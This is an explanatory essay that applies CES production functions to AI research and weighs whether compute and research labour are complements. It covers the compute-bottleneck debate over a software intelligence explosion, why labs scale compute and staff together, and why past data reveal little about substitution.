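# Why AI research rarely gains compute or researchers alone, and why their complementarity is hard to measure

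## Research compute, research labour and why their complementarity matters

AI research has two main inputs. Research compute is the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments in search of better methods. Research labour is the thinking, coding and judgement that goes into those experiments, whether from people or AI systems. Anyone forecasting how fast AI would improve once AI systems do the research has to ask how the pace of progress would change if research labour rose a thousandfold while research compute stayed the same.

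The figure of a thousand is based on an estimate by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a language model writes). On research tasks, models write about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one human working day. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

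Forethought, a research organisation, uses a similar multiple in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It takes full automation to mean that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, giving 900 times the labour on the same experimental compute. Forethought guesses that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how well extra labour can make up for the lack of extra compute.

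### What each input does in a research project

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides AI research into six phases, a framework OpenAI used in 2026 to sort the work of its coding agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the phases are choosing a research direction, designing an approach, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Labour is the main input to every phase except running experiments, which depends mainly on compute.

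Suppose a researcher suspects that training a model on the same data in a different order would let it reach the same ability with less compute. Coming up with the idea is labour, and so are the days spent writing the code and preparing the dataset. Testing it takes compute. The researcher trains one small model with the change and one without, then repeats the comparison at two or three larger sizes, because a gain at small scale can vanish at a larger one. Interpreting the results takes labour again. The researcher checks whether the gap is bigger than the noise between two identical runs, whether it grows or shrinks with size, and whether there is a bug, then uses the answers to decide what to try next.

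At several points in this loop, one input can substitute for the other. A researcher with little compute can think harder about which experiment to run, or run a smaller one and extrapolate. A researcher with spare compute but no time can have a program try five hundred settings overnight. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe the disagreement as whether careful design and selection can replace a great many experiments, or whether ideas eventually need a compute-heavy test that cleverness can't avoid.

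Research compute is the compute used for experiments, as distinct from the compute used for a released model's final training run or for serving users. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 percent into final training runs. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Here, those chips count as a source of research labour, and only the chips that run experiments count as research compute.

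### The production function and its ceilings

A production function is a formula that gives output for each combination of inputs. For a bakery, it would give the number of loaves per day for any number of ovens and bakers. The one that dominates this debate is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Economists usually use K for physical capital, L for labour and Y for economic output. In the AI version, K is research compute, L is research labour and Y is the pace of software progress, each scaled so that today's level is 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour.

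The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The elasticity is the percentage change in the cost-minimising ratio of inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. For example, if bakers' wages rise 10 percent relative to the rent on ovens, and an owner who wants to make the same number of loaves as cheaply as possible switches to 5 percent more ovens per baker, σ is about 0.5. "Constant elasticity" means that σ would be the same whether a bakery had one oven per baker or fifty.

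When σ is below 1 (ρ below 0), the inputs are complements. For example, a company with ten buses gains almost nothing from its hundredth driver. When σ is above 1 (ρ above 0), the inputs are substitutes, like a dishwashing machine and people at the sink, since enough people can replace the machine entirely. The borderline case, σ = 1 and ρ = 0, is the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1 − α). A field and farmhands roughly fit this case. With equal weights, every doubling of the farmhands on the same field raises the harvest by 41 percent. Farmhands without a field harvest nothing, but once they have one, adding more of them can raise the harvest without limit.

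When compute and labour are complements (ρ < 0), adding labour with compute fixed raises output only up to a ceiling. With K = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = [0.5 + 0.5L^ρ]^(1/ρ). As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), or 2^(1/|ρ|). This ceiling is 2 at ρ = −1, about 5.7 at ρ = −0.4 and 32 at ρ = −0.2. The table gives the pace of progress, relative to today, that the formula yields for several increases in labour with compute fixed.

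| ρ | σ | Labour ×2 | Labour ×10 | Labour ×1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

In the thousandfold case, research could therefore be anywhere from twice to hundreds of times as fast, depending on ρ, and small differences in ρ near zero change the result a lot.

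The ceilings are also sensitive to α, which gets too little attention. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of a leading laboratory's research spending. If a company spends efficiently, that share is the natural value for α at today's input mix. With α at two-thirds, the ceiling falls from 32 to under 8 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to under 3 at ρ = −0.4.

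Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for AI research. Forecasters use values from roughly −1.2 to −0.15, taken from studies of other parts of the economy. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from AI companies' data, but two versions of the formula gave opposite answers, and Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

### Why a ceiling matters for a software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI accelerates AI progress by improving its own software, without more hardware. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. This loop increases research labour but not research compute. If the two are complements, each further increase in labour contributes less to progress.

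Whitfill and Wu make this exact. In their model the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. F is research effort, which the CES function produces from compute and labour. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the next ones, and a value below 1 means that each further percentage gain gets harder to find. Once AI does the research, labour grows in proportion to A. Explosive growth then requires:

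- φ + λ > 1 if compute and labour are substitutes;
- φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case;
- φ > 1 if they are complements.

The last condition is far more demanding than the others. If compute and labour are complements, F levels off no matter how many AI researchers are added, so growth can explode only if past discoveries speed up new ones enough without any increase in research effort. But then a fixed team of humans could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

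Even in the Cobb-Douglas case, where there is no ceiling, fixed compute can slow progress considerably. Researchers summarise the strength of the loop as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and peters out if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which ignore compute, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Allowing for a compute share of two-thirds cuts these to a third of their value, which puts them all below 1. Forethought also assumes Cobb-Douglas but reaches a median of 1.2 for the comparable number, using different data, a compute share of one half and upward adjustments for gains in capability. Researchers therefore disagree about r as well as σ.

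Even recent forecasts leave the matter open. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds a software intelligence explosion in 49 percent of simulations. The model includes the compute used to run AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments. Tadepalli states that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour and could block an explosion in a way the model does not cover.

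### The bottleneck argument and the replies to it

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) is the best-known statement of the sceptical case. It argues that software progress needs both cognitive effort and data from experiments. Among fields of software, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both at around three to four times a year, which suggests that experiments matter. If the inputs are complements, an acceleration lasts only until compute runs short, after which further acceleration requires building and installing more chips. Epoch AI had no estimate of σ for AI research, so it borrowed a value of 0.7 from US manufacturing and concluded that an explosion would end before software became even ten times more efficient. It added that programming libraries, laboratory equipment and (by early 2025)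 AI coding tools had already automated parts of research without any explosion in output.

Epoch AI acknowledged that the evidence was of low quality and that σ in AI research might be 1 or more. It argued that because most of the economy shows complementarity, we should expect it in AI research too until evidence shows otherwise.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), partly by questioning the use of borrowed estimates of σ. These estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, and the forecast extrapolates them over several orders of magnitude. They also measure what happens when a firm gets more workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Estimates over longer periods tend to find σ closer to 1, perhaps because firms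 need time to reorganise around an abundant input. AI researchers who think very fast might do so in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust a ρ of −0.4, but they don't establish a ρ near zero, because nobody has tested the formula over such a range with either value.

Davidson also argues that it is implausible that unlimited, maximally intelligent researchers could speed up today's progress no more than sixfold. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every layer of the software and come up with far better ideas. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. These estimates rest on conversations with AI researchers and on judgement, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling and defend it. Progress may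 also need only one approach that isn't held back by compute. If new architectures demand huge experiments, better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools) or better training data may not, and researchers will move to whichever approach suits abundant labour.

The most fundamental reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI capability. Compute matters because it is used to run experiments, so the supposedly fixed input in effect grows.

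Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, which use nearly as much compute as the largest current training runs. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments that fit into a research budget, because an efficiency gain makes the frontier training run and the experiment more productive in the same proportion. There is some evidence that the size of an experiment matters. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a 2025 guest essay for Epoch AI, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its advantage is large at high training compute and relatively small at low compute, so a small experiment would have understated it.

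Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. This history is weaker evidence than it looks, because research labour also grew a great deal and could have hidden a tightening constraint. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on extrapolation. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from runs at a thousandth of frontier scale, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same budget. A fixed factor of a thousand doesn't affect whether progress can explode, but a factor that keeps rising as AI researchers improve would. Chan and colleagues say only that extrapolation from very small scales already works in some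 cases and might get better with more research.

Davidson's conclusion is closer to Epoch AI's than the argument suggests. Compute probably isn't a tight constraint early on, but it may well become one later. In the table, a thousandfold rise in labour gives a pace of 10 for ρ = −0.2 and 32 for ρ = 0, while a hundred-thousandfold rise gives about 20 and 316. Davidson puts a 10 to 40 percent chance on a software intelligence explosion, here meaning a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

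### Imbalanced scale-ups

Optimists and sceptics can't get much further by argument, but an imbalanced scale-up would give them evidence about σ. This is a large increase in one research input while the other stays fixed or grows much less. A balanced expansion gives no such evidence. If compute and labour both grow by a factor n, the CES function multiplies output by n at every value of ρ, so both sides would predict the same result.

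The imbalance also has to be large. When labour doubles on fixed compute, the complementary and Cobb-Douglas rows of the table differ by only a few hundredths, from 1.33 to 1.41, and no measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect that. At ten times the labour, ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 still give similar values, 2.8 and 3.2. At a thousand times, they differ by a factor of three, and ρ = −1 is far below both. If a laboratory multiplied its research labour a thousandfold on the same chips and then progressed thirty times as fast, that would rule out the low ceilings without relying on manufacturing data. If its progress levelled off at five times the original rate, that would support most of what the sceptics claim, provided that duplicated effort wasn't the cause. Comparison with a similar laboratory that had expanded both inputs would help to check this.

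A jump in compute with a fixed staff would also be informative, because the formula treats the two inputs alike and caps what extra compute can do for a fixed number of researchers. This test is less direct, because the inputs may not be symmetric in real research. The length of the trial matters in either case. If firms need time to reorganise around an abundant input, researchers would still be working in the old way during a trial of a few weeks, and compute would look like a harder limit than it is.

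## Why AI companies expand compute and staff together

AI companies have little reason to expand only compute or only staff as a test. A company that wants as much research as possible for its money will usually buy compute and hire people together. The more strongly the two inputs complement each other, the more research it loses by expanding one alone.

### The company's choice

Let w be the yearly cost of one researcher and r the yearly rent of one unit of compute. (This r is a price, not the r that measures the strength of the self-improvement loop.) A team of L researchers with K units of compute costs wL + rK a year. The company wants to reach a given research effort F at the lowest cost, where F is the CES function of K and L.

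Suppose the last million dollars spent on compute added more to research than the last million spent on staff. The company could then move money from staff to compute and get more research for the same budget. It gains by doing this until the last dollar adds equally much on either side, or in other words until the ratio of the two marginal products equals the ratio of the two prices:

[α/(1 − α)] × (K/L)^(ρ − 1) = r/w

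Solving for K/L and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where the constant is σ ln[α/(1 − α)]. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, the cheapest mix has 1.4 times as much compute per researcher at σ = 0.5, twice as much at σ = 1 and four times as much at σ = 2. Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt by Whitfill and Wu to estimate σ from such price differences.

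This condition doesn't depend on the size of the budget. At fixed prices, a company with ten times the money buys ten times the compute and hires ten times the people, whether σ is 0.5 or 2. Joint growth of chips and staff at fixed prices therefore doesn't show that AI research needs both, because a company whose inputs were good substitutes would expand in the same way.

### What an imbalance costs

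Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on compute and $1 billion on researchers, and this is the cheapest mix (α = 0.5, with both inputs and research effort scaled to 1). Investors then give it another $8 billion a year. If it splits the new money evenly, it has five times as much of each input and five times the research effort. If it spends all of it on staff and pay stays the same, it has nine times as many researchers using the same chips. The table gives the resulting research effort and the total budget the laboratory would need to reach an effort of 5 by hiring alone.

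| ρ | σ | Effort if all $8bn goes to staff | Budget for an effort of 5 without more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | impossible |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | about $1,700bn |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.7 | $55bn |
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 | $26bn |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.0 | $13bn |

With an even split, an effort of 5 costs $10 billion in every row. If the inputs are good substitutes, hiring alone wastes a fifth of the possible research, which a company might accept for a while if chips were hard to get. If they are strong complements, it wastes almost two-thirds. This makes σ hard to measure, because companies try hardest to avoid imbalance when observing it would reveal the most. A laboratory in the top row that increased its spending fivefold through hiring alone and less than doubled its research would be strong evidence of a low ceiling, but no sensible executive would let that happen.

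Small imbalances have much less effect. If the laboratory puts $4 billion into compute and $6 billion into staff, research effort is 4.8 at ρ = −1 and 4.9 at ρ = 0, compared with 5 for the even split. Executives can therefore get the mix somewhat wrong without losing much research effort, and outsiders can't learn much about ρ from the mistake.

### What moves the mix

The price of compute relative to researchers changes over time. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while pay has risen. OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost about £2.3 million each, according to its accounts as reported in Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). The average was £1.1 million the year before, according to BriefTea's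 *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. Cheaper chips and more expensive staff both push a company towards more compute per researcher.

Both prices are hard to measure, though. About two-thirds of the British staff costs were share awards, whose value depends on what investors think of OpenAI. The British office is also small, so its pay may not be representative of the whole company. Renting compute can also get more expensive. By May 2026, the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic.

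Delays also change the mix of compute and staff, at least for a time. A laboratory that decides to double its research team has to find the people, wait for them to leave their old jobs and have experienced colleagues teach them how its code and experiments work. Until they can work independently, the new hires may even lower the team's output. Getting chips also takes time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Installing the hardware adds a further delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months for this in May 2025 but had cut the delay to weeks by the end of the year.

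Reducing compute can be slower than adding it. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic has obligations that run for years and include minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. An investor quoted in the article puts the commitments at $637 billion. Some contracts are easier to end. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $3.1 billion a month for compute, but either company can end that deal with 90 days' notice.

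Lack of money is currently a less likely cause of imbalance. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The supply of compute looks tighter than financing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects that year.

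A chip shortage tends to hold back hiring too. In the CES function, the amount an extra researcher adds depends only on compute per researcher. If a laboratory receives half the chips it planned for, its last hire is as productive as planned only if it also hires half as many people. It has a reason to hire more than that if the shortage makes each remaining bit of research more valuable, but this reason is weaker when compute and researchers are strong complements. A rich company that can't get chips probably still hires some people instead, which would produce some of the imbalance needed to measure complementarity.

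Companies also buy a great deal of compute to serve customers, and much of it can run experiments too. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it signed large new compute deals with Amazon and Google in April. Such purchases raise total compute per employee without necessarily giving any researcher more chips. When demand surges, companies may even move chips from research to serving customers for a few months, until new capacity arrives.

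### Why a surplus doesn't last

Suppose a data centre opens early and a laboratory has more research compute than it planned for. Its researchers will fill the machines within days by running larger tests, repeating uncertain ones or letting a program search through settings they would otherwise have chosen by judgement. The company can also move the chips to serving customers. The extra experiments may be worth much less than the usual ones, but outsiders will see nothing unusual because the chips are in use.

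A company can also rent its chips to someone else. In 2026 xAI, Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a rival that was short of compute. Epoch AI estimates the data centre's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents (computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip), out of the 600,000 to 700,000 that xAI probably used at the end of 2025. The deal also covers part of a second site and costs Anthropic up to $15 billion a year. xAI was expanding the second site at the same time, so it had not given up on compute, but it evidently valued the rent more than what its own researchers would have done with those chips.

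A surplus of people is harder to get rid of, but researchers can work on datasets, tools or products while they wait for chips, and the company can slow its hiring. Rapid growth also corrects imbalances quickly. If a laboratory has 50 percent too many staff for its compute and stops hiring, compute that grows 3.7-fold a year catches up in less than four months. If it has 50 percent too much compute and stops buying, staff that grow 2.3-fold a year catch up in about six months. A research project can easily take that long before its results reach a model that outsiders can test, so the imbalance would be gone before it had visibly affected progress.

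### How fast the mix is changing

The growth rates in this example are OpenAI's. Ho and Whitfill used its compute spending and headcount from 2022 to 2025 to estimate that its compute grew at a log rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. A log rate of g means multiplication by e^g each year, so compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Compute per employee grew at the difference between the two log rates, 0.45, which is a factor of about 1.6 a year, or a doubling about every year and a half.

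Newer figures for compute are similar. The data centres OpenAI rents had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

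Headcount data are patchier. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports growth of 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the frontier laboratories' combined headcount grew 2- to 3-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. *OpenAI Doubles Down*, a second-hand report on the site aiscroll, says OpenAI aims to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, about double its previous number.

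Anthropic's headcount can be roughly estimated from its revenue. Fried reports $6.6 million of revenue per employee at the end of the third quarter of 2026, and the quarterly figures in Parekh add up to about $35 billion over the preceding twelve months. If both revenue figures cover the same twelve months, Anthropic would have had a little over 5,000 employees. The Information reported 300 in late 2023, up from 85 at the start of that year, so headcount would have grown about 2.8-fold a year since late 2023.

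| Company and period | Compute, growth per year | Staff, growth per year | Compute per employee, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022–2025 (spending) | 3.7× | 2.3× | 1.6× |
| OpenAI, 2023–2025 (computing power) | 4× | about 2× | about 2× |
| OpenAI, 2026 (spending) | 3× | 2× (planned) | 1.5× |
| Anthropic, 2023–2026 (spending) | 4× | about 2.8× | 1.4× |

Compute per employee thus grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2 each year. That is fast by the standards of most industries, and it has greatly changed the ratio of compute to staff since 2012. But at 1.6-fold a year, a thousandfold change would take about 15 years. Forecasters care about a change in the opposite direction, in which automating research would give each unit of compute far more labour. AI coding agents may already be reversing the trend, because they add research labour that doesn't appear in a headcount.

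The table is only a rough guide to the input mix. Three of its rows use spending, which understates the growth of computing power when chips get cheaper. The staff figures cover all employees, not only researchers. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database tries to count full-time permanent staff, but companies differ in what they outsource, and its figures for DeepMind leave out some support roles that a headcount for OpenAI would include. Epoch AI has also found laboratories advertising more technical jobs helping clients deploy AI, so research staff may have grown more slowly than the total.

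Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts compute for research and for serving users together. The share that goes to users has probably risen at Anthropic, where revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times that of a year earlier but compute costs were only four times as high. If so, research compute grew less than fourfold. Research staff and research compute may both have grown more slowly than the totals, so the error in the last column could be in either direction.

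Chip supply could slow the change in the mix of compute and staff within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute could grow faster than the world's total if they took a larger share. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's stock triples, would use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's stock. That stock grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a company that could no longer increase its share would still expand its compute about as fast as its staff, unless chip production slowed.

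### Do companies really optimise?

Executives don't set budgets by calculating the best ratio of compute to researchers, and leading companies spend quite different amounts on compute. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that it was spending somewhat less than some other companies. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the newsletter writer taekim argues that Anthropic underestimated how fast demand for compute would grow. If a leading company can misjudge its needs this badly, there is little reason to expect any of them to keep the right ratio of chips to researchers.

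The condition surely doesn't hold in any given month, but the argument only requires that companies correct large and costly imbalances. Anthropic tried to correct its compute shortage by signing with Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and xAI within a few months, and Epoch AI thinks it may be paying a large premium for Colossus 1. Its mistake also concerned total compute, in a year when customers wanted far more than expected, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's researchers had too few chips for their number.

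Companies would tend to expand both compute and staff even if they ignored costs. A successful funding round pays for both chips and salaries. Chips also help with recruitment, because researchers who care about their work will prefer a place where they can run experiments. When Meta rebuilt its AI division in 2025, it offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised the new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". The objection therefore weakens the claim that companies choose exactly the cost-minimising mix, but it gives little reason to expect large imbalances.

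Planning mistakes could provide evidence about σ. If a late shipment left one laboratory short of research compute for a year, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, outsiders could compare it with its rivals. A shortage caused by a surge in customers would be much less useful, because the laboratory probably already had unusually good models or researchers. In either case, outsiders would need to know how many chips and people were assigned to experiments, and laboratories don't usually publish either number. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to release detailed spending on experimental compute over time, and staff counts that separate researchers from engineers and senior people from junior ones.

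## Why past growth says little about substitution

Deliberate imbalances between compute and staff are rare, so forecasters might try to estimate σ from the history of AI research instead. They can do so only if growth changed the ratio of compute to staff. Laboratories have multiplied both many times over since 2012 and greatly improved their methods, but researchers disagree about whether the ratio rose a lot or fell.

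### A constant mix fits every elasticity

Suppose a laboratory always has four units of compute per researcher. Putting K = 4L into the CES function gives

Y = L × [α × 4^ρ + (1 − α)]^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5, the factor after L is 1.6 at ρ = −1, 2 at ρ = 0 and 2.25 at ρ = 0.5. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the laboratory, so doubling the laboratory doubles its research effort in all three cases. Research effort also has no natural unit, so an economist can multiply the ρ = −1 version by 1.25 and get exactly the same history as the ρ = 0 version, however many years the data cover.

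Prices don't help measure substitution as long as they and the ratio of compute to researchers stay the same. If a unit of compute costs a quarter as much as a researcher, four units per researcher is the cheapest mix at ρ = 0 with a weight on compute of α = 0.5, and also at ρ = −1 with α = 0.8. Nobody knows α in advance, so both pairs of values fit the observed prices and output. They predict different output only at a ratio the laboratory has never used.

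### How much a change in the mix reveals

When the mix does change, the different versions separate slowly at first. Kmenta (1967), in *On Estimation of the CES Production Function*, derived an approximation that shows how slowly. With constant returns to scale, and with the sign of ρ used here (Kmenta's is the opposite), it is

ln Y ≈ α ln K + (1 − α) ln L + ½ρα(1 − α)(ln K/L)²

The first two terms are the Cobb-Douglas function in logarithms. ρ enters only through the last term. If K and L are both 1 at the start, this term is zero until the mix changes, then grows with the square of the change, so it is tiny when the change is small.

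With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and compute fixed at 1, the last term is −0.05 × (ln L)². If labour doubles, the term is −0.024, so research effort is 2.4 percent below the Cobb-Douglas value. The table compares the approximation with the exact formula.

| Increase in labour | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.4, exact | ρ = −0.4, approximation | Exact shortfall from Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.4% |
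| ×10 | 3.16 | 2.45 | 2.43 | 23% |
| ×100 | 10 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 61% |
| ×1,000 | 31.6 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 85% |

The approximation works well up to about a tenfold imbalance. Beyond that it exaggerates the effect of complementarity, and once labour has grown about 150-fold it predicts that more labour reduces output, which never happens in the real formula. Kmenta calculated similar errors. For a tenfold imbalance in either direction, the approximation was within 3 percent at ρ = −0.5 and 6 to 12 percent too low at ρ = −1.

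Kmenta also tried the method on the US economy outside farming from 1947 to 1960. He estimated σ at 0.67, close to the manufacturing value that sceptics apply to AI research. But the standard error of ρ was almost as large as ρ itself, so the data gave no reason to reject Cobb-Douglas. A rough 95 percent range for ρ runs from −1.35 to 0.37, which includes every value forecasters use for AI.

The economist Richard Nelson pointed out the same weakness in 1965. *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions* (Nerlove, 1967) gives Nelson's formula for growth rates, which has the same squared term. In an example there, US capital grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than the labour force between 1947 and 1960, and assuming σ = 0.5 instead of 1 lowers predicted output growth by about a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Nerlove replied that σ could matter much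 more over long periods, or when one input grows much faster than the other.

AI companies have grown far faster than the post-war economy, but a few years of their growth still provide little evidence about substitution. If compute and researchers start with equal weights, OpenAI's expansion from 2022 to 2025 would have multiplied research effort by 25 in the Cobb-Douglas case and by 23 at ρ = −0.4.

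### The noise in measured progress

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so economists would have to infer it from algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how capability rises with training compute by comparing models that share a training recipe, then attributes the remaining improvement among the best models to algorithms. Its central estimate is that algorithms become about 9 times as efficient each year, with a range of 3 to 40.

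Suppose the central estimate is right and a laboratory doubles its labour on fixed compute. If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, the yearly logarithmic gain rises by a factor of 1.38 at ρ = −0.4 and 1.41 in the Cobb-Douglas case. Algorithms would then become 21 times as efficient each year in the first case and 22 times in the second. An economist would struggle to tell these apart, because the method's range for a single rate is 3 to 40.

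This comparison slightly overstates the difficulty, because much of the range comes from uncertainty about how capability depends on compute. An error there would distort the estimates before and after the change in similar ways, so their ratio could be more precise than either estimate. It would still have to be dozens of times more precise to reveal a difference of 2.4 percent.

Estimates of past growth also depend on the measure used. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the GPT-2 language model's score at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or only about 2.5-fold a year. They add that a fuller account would include performance on practical tasks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that software progress is very fast, but that the estimates rest on limited observational data and doubtful statistical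 assumptions.

Rising compute can also inflate measured algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the same innovations save much more compute in large models than in small ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, but the gain could be only 20-fold at 10^16 training operations, a very small amount by current standards. Most of the gain at 2023 scale came from replacing an older architecture, the LSTM, with the transformer. A company that trained bigger models would therefore appear to have made more algorithmic progress, even if its researchers had discovered nothing new. Chan and colleagues raise this problem for estimates of the returns to research, since compute and software improved together. It is just as serious for estimates of σ, because some of the progress credited to research compute may come from larger training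 runs.

### The shift since AlexNet

Over a longer period, the ratio of compute to labour seems to have changed enough to overcome these problems. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or perhaps four. These are rough guesses, but if they are right, compute per unit of labour has risen by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

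Greenblatt argues that strong complementarity is incompatible with such a shift. If ρ = −0.4 and both inputs matter equally today, 10 percent more of either raises research effort by about 5 percent. With the same ρ, 10 percent more researchers in 2012, when compute was much scarcer relative to people, would have raised it by only 0.1 to 0.25 percent. Greenblatt doubts that more or better researchers would have added so little at the start of the boom.

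Assuming that the inputs were balanced in 2012 leads to the opposite problem. Today's laboratories would have so much compute that adding 10 percent would be nearly useless, and they should spend only a tiny share of their research budgets on it, but they appear to spend about two-thirds. A Cobb-Douglas function avoids both problems, because a 10 percent increase in either input has the same effect at every mix. Mild complementarity also avoids them. At ρ = −0.1 and with today's inputs in balance, 10 percent more researchers in 2012 would have added about 2.6 percent.

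Greenblatt imagines a company that has today's compute but only one researcher, who thinks slowly. If this company assumed that its inputs were in balance, it would conclude from the formula at ρ = −0.4 that no number of brilliant colleagues could make it more than about six times as fast. Real laboratories are obviously much more than six times as fast as this company. Tom Davidson replies that the company would be wrong to assume a balance, because with one researcher, extra staff would be worth a great deal and extra compute nothing. Today's companies pay high prices for both chips and researchers, so neither input seems to be a hard limit on the other, and equal weights are a reasonable starting point.

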